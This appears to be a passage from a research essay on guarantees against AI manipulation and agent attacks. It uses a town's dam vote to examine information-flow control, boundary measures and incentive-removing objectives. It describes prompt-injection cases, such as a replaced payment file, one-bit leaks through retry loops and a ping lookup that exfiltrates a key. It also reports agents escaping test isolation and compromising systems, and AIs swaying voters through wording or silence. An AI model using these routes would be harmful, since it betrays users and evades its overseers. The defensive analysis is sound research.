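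With suitable rules, FIDES stopped all the attacks counted in AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues note that the count excludes two attacks the rules were not meant to cover. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded against each design Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES. In May 2026, Microsoft offered FIDES to developers as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework (Microsoft, 2026).

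FIDES does not track secrets that leak through decisions. Suppose an agent sends the word "rich!" to a stranger if a bank balance exceeds some threshold. The word isn't secret, but its arrival reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in a rival system, CaMeL, which does try to track decisions. CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter when the program changes the variable. A program can leave a variable unchanged exactly when the balance is high, so the unchanged variable reveals the high balance but keeps its public label. An AI can influence people in much the same way by staying silent before a vote.

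Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda to rule out such leaks. It is a small programming language in which every value has a label. They proved a noninterference theorem for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

Because a language model's answers are partly random, the theorem compares probabilities instead of single results. Take two situations that differ only in data that must not affect an observer, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q in each. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists for which

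$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \ \text{ for every } q, \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so they must be identical. If it sometimes runs forever, they may differ, but by no more than the average of the two probabilities of never finishing. The dam vote would fail this test. One resident has a 40% probability of voting yes and 60% of voting no after the plain wording, and the reverse after the alarming one. An ω that covered both cases would need at least 60% for yes and 60% for no, or 120% in total. A noninterference clause would need this kind of comparison in a town whose votes vary from day to day anyway.

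LLMbda also has an explicit command for endorsement. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secrets, whatever an attacker puts into the data. The theorem does not protect the agent's actions in the same way, because endorsement exists to let untrusted data affect them. In tests with three language models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues consider information-flow control unable to prevent such attacks, since the agent would have to recognise from the meaning of the text that something was wrong. Information-flow control would also not protect a town's office from a true but alarming forecast that arrived through the proper channel.

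*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) makes the agent write out its complete plan before it uses any tool. A checker then follows the labels through each step, including both branches of every decision, and rejects the whole plan if any step breaks a rule. The agent gets no second try, so it cannot keep adjusting a bad plan until the checker accepts it. SPA also keeps the labels on stored data. If the agent saves a forged invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the account number still counts as untrusted. The guarantee applies to each plan the checker accepts and depends on whoever runs the system having set the rules and labels correctly.

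### What the guarantees cost

Label checks make agents much less useful in most of these tests. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another system with label-based controls, which its developers tested on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Garby and colleagues report that system's results, and also ran CaMeL themselves on the banking tasks. The rows below come from different tasks and models, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

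| System and tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, all AgentDojo tasks | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, tasks spread over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| CaMeL, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Slack | 71% | 38% |
| LLMbda agent, banking | (checks always on) | 75.0% |

About 53% of SPA's runs stopped because the checker rejected the plan, usually because the plan fed untrusted data into a tool that required trusted data. Many ordinary tasks involve this, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. The LLMbda agent avoids many of these failures because it may endorse data. When Garby and colleagues removed that ability, the agent completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another. With its checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and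 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced the number of tasks it completed by 6.3%.

The benefit is harder to establish from these experiments. On the standard tasks, SPA's label checks reduced successful attacks from four out of 949 (0.4%) to zero. On tasks spread over several requests, they reduced the rate from 0.3% to 0.2%. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* resisted all 105 attacks even with its rules switched off. Garby and colleagues explain part of this. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack in the banking tests, the attack needs a tool that an agent with a fixed plan would never use, so planning first already defeats most of the attacks in the benchmark. A proof is more useful against attacks nobody has tried yet, but a benchmark of known attacks gives little idea of how much more.

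### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, an engineer can see which inputs go into each result. The sum of two prices, for example, depends only on those prices. A language model, however, mixes all its inputs, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains. When it has read a hundred emails and written one sentence, nobody can reliably tell which emails shaped the sentence, so a cautious system has to give the sentence the strictest label on any of those emails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive this way, and recommends Willison's two-model design as a remedy.

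*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this spread, known as *label creep*, without a language model. Simulated agents worked through tasks of 20 steps and passed results along fixed connections. An agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on. When 4 of the 20 steps introduced sensitive data, routing everything through one central agent raised the share of steps with the sensitive label by about 5 percentage points, compared with direct connections between the agents that needed them. More agents and more direct links reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout did not stop label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need some form of declassification.

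A town would have the same problem with integrity labels. If the flood plan uses the AI's forecast, the plan becomes untrusted, and so does the budget that relies on it. After a few years, almost every document might need an endorsement before the council could act on it. Officers who have to approve nearly everything are unlikely to read it all carefully. The town would probably do better to endorse a few narrow facts early, such as the storm category, and keep the rest of the AI's text out of its records.

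### Channels missing from the model

All these guarantees cover only the channels included in the model of the system. CaMeL, for instance, checks labels inside a program, but an unchecked loop restarts that program after each failure. A secret can affect whether the checker blocks an attempt, which leaks one bit. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker who can make the loop run repeatedly can extract the entire secret, one bit at a time. Their theorem allows a leak through programs that never finish, and it assumes that all sources of data are inside the program. Girrens and Wang exclude side channels in the underlying machinery.

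Some missing channels look harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up the other computer's name on the network. An attacker could trick the agent into putting a stolen password-like key into that name, and the lookup would then deliver the key to the attacker's server. The paper also mentions a larger breach, in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gregory and colleagues add that these agents communicated through shared channels.

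The AI in the dam vote could send every forecast through the message office and still reach residents by other routes. It could advertise in a newspaper they read, advise the neighbouring town, or offer jobs that depend on the dam. If an agreement forbade every channel it did not list, all of these would be breaches, but the town would still have to discover them. The town could not close some channels without giving up trade with the AI, because anything the AI buys or sells may change local prices and therefore what residents think a dam is worth.

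## Information barriers around people and communities

Security labels can follow data through a computer, but nobody can label a person's thoughts, so a similar rule for people has to specify which routes into a person are legitimate. Critch treats perception as the legitimate route, and *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives a formula for information that enters by any other route. The town in the dam vote could apply this formula to each resident and to itself as a whole.

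### The four parts of a living system

Critch treats the world as a *Markov chain*, a sequence of states in which the past affects the future only through the present. He divides each state into four parts, which together cover everything in the world without overlapping:

- the *environment* E, which is everything outside the system;
- the *viscera* V, its interior, such as a resident's organs and beliefs;
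- the *passive boundary* P, those features of its surface that the environment mostly controls, which serve as perceptions;
- the *active boundary* A, those features of its surface that the viscera mostly control, which serve as actions.

For a resident listening to the radio, E includes the AI and the transmitter, P is what reaches her ears, V includes her fears about the storm, and A includes her vote.

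The line between P and A is not always clear. Scott Garrabrant, who works on related mathematics, objected that both sides, or neither, may control some parts of a surface. Critch replied that one could measure each side's share with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among collaborators. Garrabrant still doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

Statisticians call a set of variables a *Markov blanket* if, once we know their values, the variables inside it and those outside it provide no further information about each other. Critch's boundary is an approximate blanket that also has a direction, since influence comes in through P and goes out through A. Two quantities measure how far a real boundary falls short of this:

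$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

*Infiltration* is the number of additional bits that the rest of the world provides about what a resident will think and do next, once we know everything about her interior, her current actions and her current perceptions. *Exfiltration* is the number of additional bits that her interior provides about what will happen next in the outside world, once we know her actions, her perceptions and the outside world's current state. A scanner that read her voting intention from her brain would raise exfiltration. In computer security terms, limiting infiltration protects integrity and limiting exfiltration protects secrecy.

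"Agg" combines the figures for all moments into one. Critch allows it to be an average, an average that gives later moments less weight, or the maximum.

### A radio and an implant

Suppose an AI tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to send out "calm" or "alarm". The radio plays each signal a day late, so what a resident hears today doesn't depend on today's toss. Her mood tomorrow depends on the radio, on an implant that receives today's signal directly, or on a mixture of the two.

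| What sets tomorrow's mood | Uncertainty before we learn today's signal | Uncertainty after | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she hears on the radio today | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The implant | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The implant on a random one day in ten, otherwise the radio | 0.29 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.05 bits |

The first row has zero infiltration even though the AI determines her mood completely, because all its influence goes through her ears.

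Measured infiltration depends heavily on how moments are combined. If the implant worked on one day in ten years, the daily average would be about 0.0003 bits, but the maximum would still be a full bit. Drafters worried about a single decisive intrusion, such as one on the eve of a vote, would therefore want the maximum. Neither would detect an implant that always sends "alarm", because infiltration, like the other measures in bits, is zero for a signal that never varies.

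The length of a time step also matters, although Critch doesn't think it crucial for his purposes. If one step is a day and the resident hears a broadcast at noon, her opinion tomorrow depends on something she had not perceived this morning, so ordinary listening counts as infiltration. If the steps are instead so short that even a radio wave needs several of them to cross the skull, and P covers the whole surface of the head, then the implant's signal also passes through P and infiltration is zero. A clause based on this measure would need to specify the length of a time step and list which physical features count as perception.

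### Decision rules and consent

The last part of Critch's definition concerns *decision rules*. A decision rule uses a system's present interior, actions and perceptions, but not its environment, to give probabilities for the system's next interior and actions. If we measure a rule's error as its average surprise in bits, infiltration at each step equals the smallest error any rule can achieve, so it is zero if some rule predicts the system perfectly. With the implant that works every day, even the best rule has an error of one bit a day.

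Critch points out that this error does not depend on how well the system decides. A town that votes foolishly, but by its own rule, has an intact boundary. This is useful in an agreement about self-government because the AI could not cite the voters' poor judgment to justify stepping in.

Critch also requires the decisions to preserve the boundary and the rule itself. He calls the corresponding rule for the outside world a *situation rule*, and it works only if the surroundings stay hospitable enough for the system to survive.

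Critch's paramecia example also explains consent in terms of decision rules. Crossing a system's boundary is not a violation if it happens through the system's own decision rule. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), gives the example of a patient who asks a surgeon to cut out a tumour. An AI that protected every boundary regardless of consent would prevent the operation. Davidad thought that Critch's broader idea of "boundary protocols", or rules for opening boundaries properly, would handle such cases, but he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

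Viruses are a harder case because the cell generally lets them in. In the discussion below *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a commenter asks how this differs from taking in nutrients, and can't find a difference without referring to what the cell prefers. The town could have the same problem. Suppose the AI persuades the council to let it run the vote count. The council followed its own decision rule in giving the AI access, so this doesn't count as a boundary violation, however the AI persuaded it.

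### Boundaries as a term of bargaining

Critch conjectures that very different parties would tend to agree on respecting boundaries. He reasons that a preference is easier to share if it can be stated in concepts that many kinds of mind would understand. Mutual information and causation are such concepts, and they suffice to define a boundary. He therefore expects boundaries to act as a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to think of it too. He calls this speculation, although he thinks there is a theorem to be found.

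If he is right, this would be an important advantage over clauses about harm or welfare, because the town and the AI could agree on the boundary without first agreeing on what is good for the town. A later essay by Critch, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), goes further and treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

However, the parties would need to agree on where the boundary is as well as on the formula. A commenter on the davidad dialogue asks when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates a boundary if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life, and how much alcohol one person may give another. The commenter also notes that property lines and municipal sovereignty depend on culture, custom and local law. A town's boundary is much more like these than like a cell's. Information theory cannot determine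 whether the dam site or the regional newspaper belongs to the town's interior, so the parties would probably have to negotiate this.

### A minimum for safety

Davidad wanted to build boundaries into an AI system. In his plan, AIs help people write a detailed formal model of the world. A powerful AI then searches for a course of action, and computers prove that this course meets a list of conditions in the model. The plan depends on what he calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, where "deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. According to this hypothesis, people can find a list of conditions they understand and that is enough to prevent a catastrophe, without writing down everything they value.

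More precisely, each condition gives every possible course of events a score of zero or less. Under the hypothesis, humanity very probably survives if all the scores are close to zero, and an AI could feasibly bring them that close. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, reports his analogy that someone who understands nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

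Davidad proposed writing most of the conditions as prohibitions on crossing Markov blankets. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), he said the essay described his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

The AI therefore probably could not protect people from cancer. Kolly and Segerie explain that a cancer grows inside the blanket around the body, so curing it would conflict with preserving the boundary. The AI could prevent violence and pandemics, which come from outside. Critch's account of consent might permit the cure if the patient asked for it, but this would require boundary protocols that nobody had yet formalised.

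In the discussion below *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, davidad defined piercing a person's boundary by comparing two models of her. In the first, the world affects her only through her normal perceptions, and in the second it may affect her by any route. An action pierces her boundary if it makes the first model less accurate, relative to the second, than it would otherwise have been. This version could probably catch an implant that always sends "alarm", as long as the first model describes people without implants. He then applied the test to a series of cases.

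| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Sound normally reaches people through their senses |
| Destroying someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Food needs a separate goal |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk out to the street |
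| Showing someone an advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect resembles ordinary human influence |

He concluded that an AI system would also need a few constructive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the air breathable. He called advertising and superhuman persuasion a weak point of the whole concept.

Davidad meant his conditions as a stopgap. According to Kolly and Segerie, he was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks until something better was available, but relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. A treaty with a superintelligence would have to last at least that long. The British government's research agency ARIA later hired davidad to direct a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he had left by 2026 and that the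 programme was continuing under Nora Ammann.

### Zero infiltration in the dam vote

Once we know what a resident heard on the radio, learning which wording the AI chose adds no information about her alarm or her vote. Infiltration is therefore zero for both wordings, even though they lead to opposite results.

The infiltration measure also fails to flag silence, because residents who hear nothing perceive an absence of news and react to it by their own rule, which leaves infiltration at zero. Davidad's version permits silence too, because it does not count withholding something useful as an impact.

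Critch's measure would detect an implant that directly varied residents' level of fear, or a drug in the water supply if its definition of perception excluded swallowing. If the boundary were drawn around the whole town, it could also detect the AI altering totals inside the voting machines. These are serious abuses, and a very capable AI might be able to commit some of them unnoticed. But persuasion is easier than brain implants and already works. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) doubts that it helps much to know that an attacker can hijack your mind only through ordinary perception.

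Davidad suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Isolated AIs of roughly human ability would check each proposed action and reject any that people could read as a message. In the dam vote, the AI would have to stay silent, and the town would build the dam without hearing about the storm. Davidad also mentioned a criterion for deception that requires a model of people's beliefs, and said he would like to see more proposals.

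### Things that move, and models of them

The neuroscientist Karl Friston popularized Markov blankets as a way to describe living things. In *Agent Boundaries Aren’t Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski argued that no such description works for anything that moves in response to its surroundings. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

Suppose a model of a field has one variable for each place at each moment. A grasshopper in the middle jumps left or right, depending on where a shadow falls. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so one drawn around the left landing place misses the grasshopper whenever it jumps right, and one drawn around both landing places always encloses some empty grass. Watching the jump doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns what happened. We could add a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but then we would already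 have found the grasshopper without using a blanket.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that a blanket can consist of any variables that make the inside and the outside independent, such as the temperature of the skin, which can be defined wherever the skin happens to be. Demski accepted this and added a note that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption. He still objected that variables chosen this way do not come with causal arrows, which Critch needs to tell perceptions from actions. Another commenter suggested deriving a coarse causal model from a detailed one so that every intervention in one matches an intervention in the other.

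Movement is perhaps a smaller problem for a treaty than for a theory of life, because the town can keep a register of residents that includes those who are travelling. But the boundary then depends on a legal decision about who belongs to the town, which makes it less objective than the boundary Critch hoped bargainers would recognise.

Demski also recommends *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, in which Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more general objection to Friston's school. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a feature of a model, but they argue that Friston and his followers often treat it as a feature of the world. Critch partly avoids this objection, because his four parts make up the complete state of the world and he rejects Friston's claim that living things minimise surprise. But nobody can record that state, so anyone who calculates infiltration has to use a model, and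 the result depends on what the model includes.

In the dam vote example, the amount of infiltration depends on how drafters define "perception". Suppose they define it as the facts in a forecast, such as the expected rainfall and wind speed, and assign everything else about the broadcast to the environment. Both wordings of the forecast contain the same facts. If the AI chooses between them by tossing a coin, its choice provides 0.12 bits of further information about whether a resident is alarmed, since 20% are alarmed with one wording and 60% with the other. The change in definition has raised infiltration from zero to 0.12 bits, although nothing in the town has changed.

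A theory of agents may not need to provide a single boundary, since a doctor studying infections and a psychologist studying beliefs may reasonably draw different lines around the same person. The parties to a treaty do need a single boundary, because they need one answer to whether a breach occurred. The flexibility may still help them when they choose that boundary. If the drafters defined perception to admit only facts, the measure would catch emotional wording, which it otherwise misses. But they would then have to decide which features of a message are facts, which is close to the question about manipulation that boundaries were supposed to avoid.

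### Harm without a crossing

Even a perfectly specified boundary would not prevent some terrible outcomes. In the discussion below *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a commenter imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops all maintenance. People die without the AI entering their bodies or minds. The compilation's author replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft and therefore a violation. This may be right, but the protection then comes from the promise, and an AI that never made one could stop maintenance without violating anything.

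Another commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes Bob, who wants to hurt Steve. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, without telling Steve. Nothing reaches Steve, so his boundary stays intact. A rule could prohibit this trick, but the commenter doubts that such patches would help against an AI that really wanted to hurt Steve, because it could think of tricks that no human would.

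A third, more general objection in the same discussion is that a boundary will be either too narrow or too wide. If it is narrow, it should be easy to describe ways of ruining a person without crossing it. If it is wide enough to rule these out, people's boundaries will overlap and everyone will constantly cross somebody else's. The rule then has to rely on implied consent, rather than the boundary, to determine what is allowed. Someone else replied that this is a conjecture, since nobody has shown that every possible boundary fails in one of these ways. The town example still illustrates the difficulty. A boundary around residents' bodies leaves their food supply exposed, but extending it to the prices they pay would make almost any purchase by the AI a crossing.

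Most people would also approve of some boundary crossings, such as killing Hitler in 1940. The compilation considers a rule that minimises the total number of violations, but objects to how close this comes to utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the best total outcome. Adding this rule would be dangerous for the town, because an AI could justify almost any intrusion by predicting that it would prevent larger ones.

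### Finding boundaries in data

An AI has to locate boundaries before it can respect them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests locating them with causal discovery, which infers from data which variables affect which others. Its author asked a member of the Causal Incentives Working Group whether this could find agents in the real world, and got the impression that the answer was "possibly".

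*Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, an essay published in December 2025, addresses the same problem and refers back to Critch's definition. In machine learning, "unsupervised" means that people have not labelled the correct answers in advance, so an unsupervised program would have to find the agents without being told where they are.

In principle, such a program could start with a table of the probability that a small system moves from any one state to any other. It could then try every division into an inside, a surface and an outside, and calculate how much information leaks between the inside and the outside. Even with a perfect table, this method has two problems. The number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of variables, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. The smallest leak is also a poor guide, because a division that puts the whole world on the inside has zero infiltration,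 since there is no environment for information to leak from.

A clear boundary also doesn't imply that there is an agent inside it. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has a reasonably clear boundary but nobody would sensibly call an agent. Critch's requirement of a self-preserving decision rule doesn't exclude rocks by itself, because the rule "stay as you are" predicts a rock almost perfectly and keeps it a rock. A search program would therefore need some further test of what counts as deciding.

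A program looking for the town might have the opposite problem. If the AI has scheduled the town's buses, drafted its budgets and answered its residents' questions for ten years, the AI and the council may appear in the data as one tightly connected system. The best blanket would then go around both, and the AI's influence on the council would count as part of the town's own decision-making. An agreement could prevent this by defining the AI as part of the environment from the start, regardless of the data.

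## Incentives to influence people, and how to remove them

Noninterference and infiltration depend on what reaches people, regardless of the AI's reasons for sending it. The gain reading depends on those reasons, so an AI interferes if it changes people because the change raises its own score. Everitt and colleagues defined this precisely in 2021. Their definition appeals to engineers, who decide what an AI's score rewards and can sometimes choose a score that people's opinions don't affect.

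### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem, with arrows from causes to their effects. It contains the agent's decisions, the utilities that add up to its score, and other variables describing its surroundings. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. No arrow leaves a utility.

In the dam vote, suppose the AI's score is the share of residents who vote for the dam. The diagram is then a single chain:

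AI's message → residents' alarm → share voting for the dam

The arrows show which variables affect which, but not how strongly. To allow calculations, Everitt and colleagues add the functions and chance inputs of a structural causal model to every variable except the decision, which stays open until the agent has a policy. They assume this policy is *optimal*, meaning no other policy has a higher expected score. This assumption lets engineers predict, imperfectly, what an agent will do without knowing how it works inside, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, one of two drafts that went into the 2021 paper. The diagrams are still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, uses them to study how people might get an AI to report what it knows.

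### The instrumental control incentive

An older concept, the *value of control*, measures how much an agent would gain if it could set a variable directly. This overstates what the agent has reason to do, because the agent may be unable to influence that variable. Carey and colleagues note that a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, even if it has no move that would make this happen. An *instrumental control incentive* covers only what the agent can achieve through its own decision.

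The definition uses a *nested counterfactual*, a counterfactual inside another one. Take a variable X, such as residents' alarm, and some alternative decision d. The calculation has two steps:

1. Work out what value X would have had if the agent had decided on d.
2. Go back to the agent's actual decision, set X by hand to the value from step 1, and calculate the score.

The result, written U with the subscript X_d, is the score the agent would get if d replaced its actual decision only as far as X is concerned. Let o stand for what the agent observes before it decides. In the version by Carey and colleagues, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation o and some alternative decision d for which

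$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid o\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the agent's ordinary expected score. If the two sides differ, part of the score depends on how the agent's decision affects X.

In the dam vote, the AI's best message is the alarming wording, which scores 0.60. We use the plain wording as d, which would have left 20% of residents alarmed. If the AI sends the alarming wording but we hold alarm at 20%, the score is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.40. Because this differs from 0.60, the AI has an incentive on residents' alarm.

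This definition covers silence, which noninterference and infiltration missed, because it counts silence as a decision like any other, even though nothing crosses the town's border. If an agreement forbids the alarming wording, the AI's best remaining choice is to say nothing, which earns 0.55. With alarm held at 20%, silence would earn only 0.40, so the incentive remains.

However, the phrase "every optimal policy" leaves a gap. Suppose the AI scores one point if a dam gets built anywhere, and it could also buy land in the next valley and build there. Buying the land earns the full point whatever the town's residents feel, so the AI has an optimal policy that doesn't use their alarm. Under the definition, it therefore has no incentive to influence their alarm. But frightening the residents would earn the same point, so the AI's score gives it no reason to prefer buying the land. A drafter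 would probably want to replace "every optimal policy" with "some optimal policy", although the definition would then cover more AIs that would never have frightened anyone.

### A path through the diagram

Everitt and colleagues proved that engineers can find possible incentives of this kind from a diagram's arrows alone. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the score. "Admits" means that at least one model with these arrows contains the incentive.

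For the first half of the proof, suppose that no such path exists. Then either the decision doesn't affect X, so X has the same value after d as it had anyway, or X doesn't affect the score, so it makes no difference what value we give X. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive.

If there is a path, it is enough to construct one model with the incentive. In this model, every variable is either 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are 0. The score then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If X is instead given the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the variables after X copy that 0 all the way to the score, which drops from 1 to 0.

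The theorem is therefore most useful when there is no path. Engineers can then rule out the incentive without measuring anything, because no choice of numbers could create it. If there is a path, the incentive depends on numbers that the diagram doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. An AI that gains a thousandth of a point by frightening the town has the same diagram as one that gains 0.20 points.

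A guarantee based on a missing path also depends on the diagram including every relevant arrow. Suppose the town scores the AI only on the accuracy of its forecasts. Alarm could still raise the score through a path that is easy to overlook, since frightened residents might volunteer to read rain gauges, and their readings would make the forecasts more accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that the causes in such a diagram often follow from how engineers design the agent and its objective. That helps identify the arrows inside a machine, where engineers built most of the connections, but helps much less in a town.

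### Repairing a recommender

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender scored on clicks has a path of this kind, from its choice of posts through the user's changed opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, so controlling them would be useful, but the recommender can't influence them because no arrow leads to them from its choice of posts.

Engineers can do little to stop posts from influencing people, so they change how the recommender is scored. They train a separate model of the user's original tastes, then score the recommender on the clicks this model predicts instead of actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions therefore doesn't raise the score. The recommender still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it keeps looking for posts that suit the user's original tastes.

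The repair works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If its training data come from people who have already scrolled through a hundred posts, its predictions will include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. Carey and colleagues mention showing each user only one post.

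They also warn about *proxies*, variables that move together with the variable the repair protects. In the town, suppose the AI's score is the number of residents who open its message. Residents decide whether to open it before they read it, so their later alarm can't affect the score, and the AI has no incentive to influence that alarm. But if residents open messages with alarming headlines more often, the AI will choose such headlines and still frighten the residents.

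### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised the repair. They divide the world into parts for which engineers can write a sensible reward and parts that are better left out of the AI's goals. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and also easy to harm on purpose. They give five reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

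- There may be no defensible ranking of the outcomes, as with people's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to write it down correctly.
- The AI may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward.
- The law may forbid such a reward, for instance one for moving the market price of an asset.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

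Residents' opinions about the dam are delicate for the first reason and perhaps the last. If a town tried to reward the AI for the *right* opinions, it would be directing the AI to produce them, which is much worse than having no reward for opinions.

Removing the incentive is enough to protect the delicate part only if that part is also *stable*, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots, but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many different directions.

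### Path-specific objectives

A *path-specific objective* is a training goal that counts what an action does to the score along some causal paths and ignores the rest. It turns the nested counterfactual from a test into a goal. Let Z be the delicate variables, a the action under consideration, and ā a default action. The AI's score for a is then, apart from a constant,

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

This is the score after action a, calculated as if the delicate variables had developed as they would have after ā. Farquhar and colleagues apply it to problems with many steps, where they must also assume a policy for the AI's later actions. In the diagram, their objective removes every arrow into the delicate variables from the AI's actions or the rest of the world. No path then runs from an action through people's opinions to the score, so by the 2021 theorem the AI has no incentive to influence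 those opinions.

Somebody has to estimate how opinions would have developed. The paper proposes three methods.

| Method | What it assumes about opinions | Example in the dam vote | Score for any message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | They develop as they would have if a trusted policy had been in charge | The trusted policy sends the plain wording, so 20% are alarmed | 0.40 |
| State baseline | They follow a known rule of natural change | Alarm normally rises from 50% to 54% as the storm season nears | 0.57 |
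| Fixed state | They stay as they are now | 50% are alarmed today | 0.55 |

With the policy baseline, both wordings score 0.40, so the AI no longer gains 0.20 from alarm. The other methods give different scores, but each still gives every message the same score, because in this example the message affects the vote only through alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled method, but it requires a simulation good enough to show what would have happened under the trusted policy. The fixed state, used in the recommender with the separately trained model, needs only a record of opinions at the start, and works if they would have changed little anyway. With any of the three methods, the estimate must not depend on the AI's current action, even indirectly, or the path is restored. Choosing the trusted policy is part of the general problem of choosing a baseline.

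### Two simulations from 2022

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in two small, early simulations, using programs far simpler than a language model. The simulations mainly help to show how the mathematics behaves.

In one of them, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can clear the way by pushing the person into a river, which itself earns no points. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the modified agent's score assumes that the person stays put. To judge the results, the team also calculated a score, hidden from both agents, that subtracts 11 points for pushing.

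| Agent | What it does | Points earned | Points once the harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes the person, takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Modified | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Modified, but acts at random 10% of the time | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person by accident. This clears the path, so the agent takes the short way and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to its surroundings without using the person as a means.

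This is less reassuring for a self-governing town. An AI with this objective has no reason to start a false rumour about a flood. But if somebody else had started one, and the AI could influence the date of the vote, it would gain from an early vote, held before the fear wore off. A clause that removed only the incentive to create such opportunities would leave the AI free to exploit them.

The other simulation reused a 2020 recommender model by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more loyal to the platform and visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing systems replaced the worst. By default, this selection favoured systems that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

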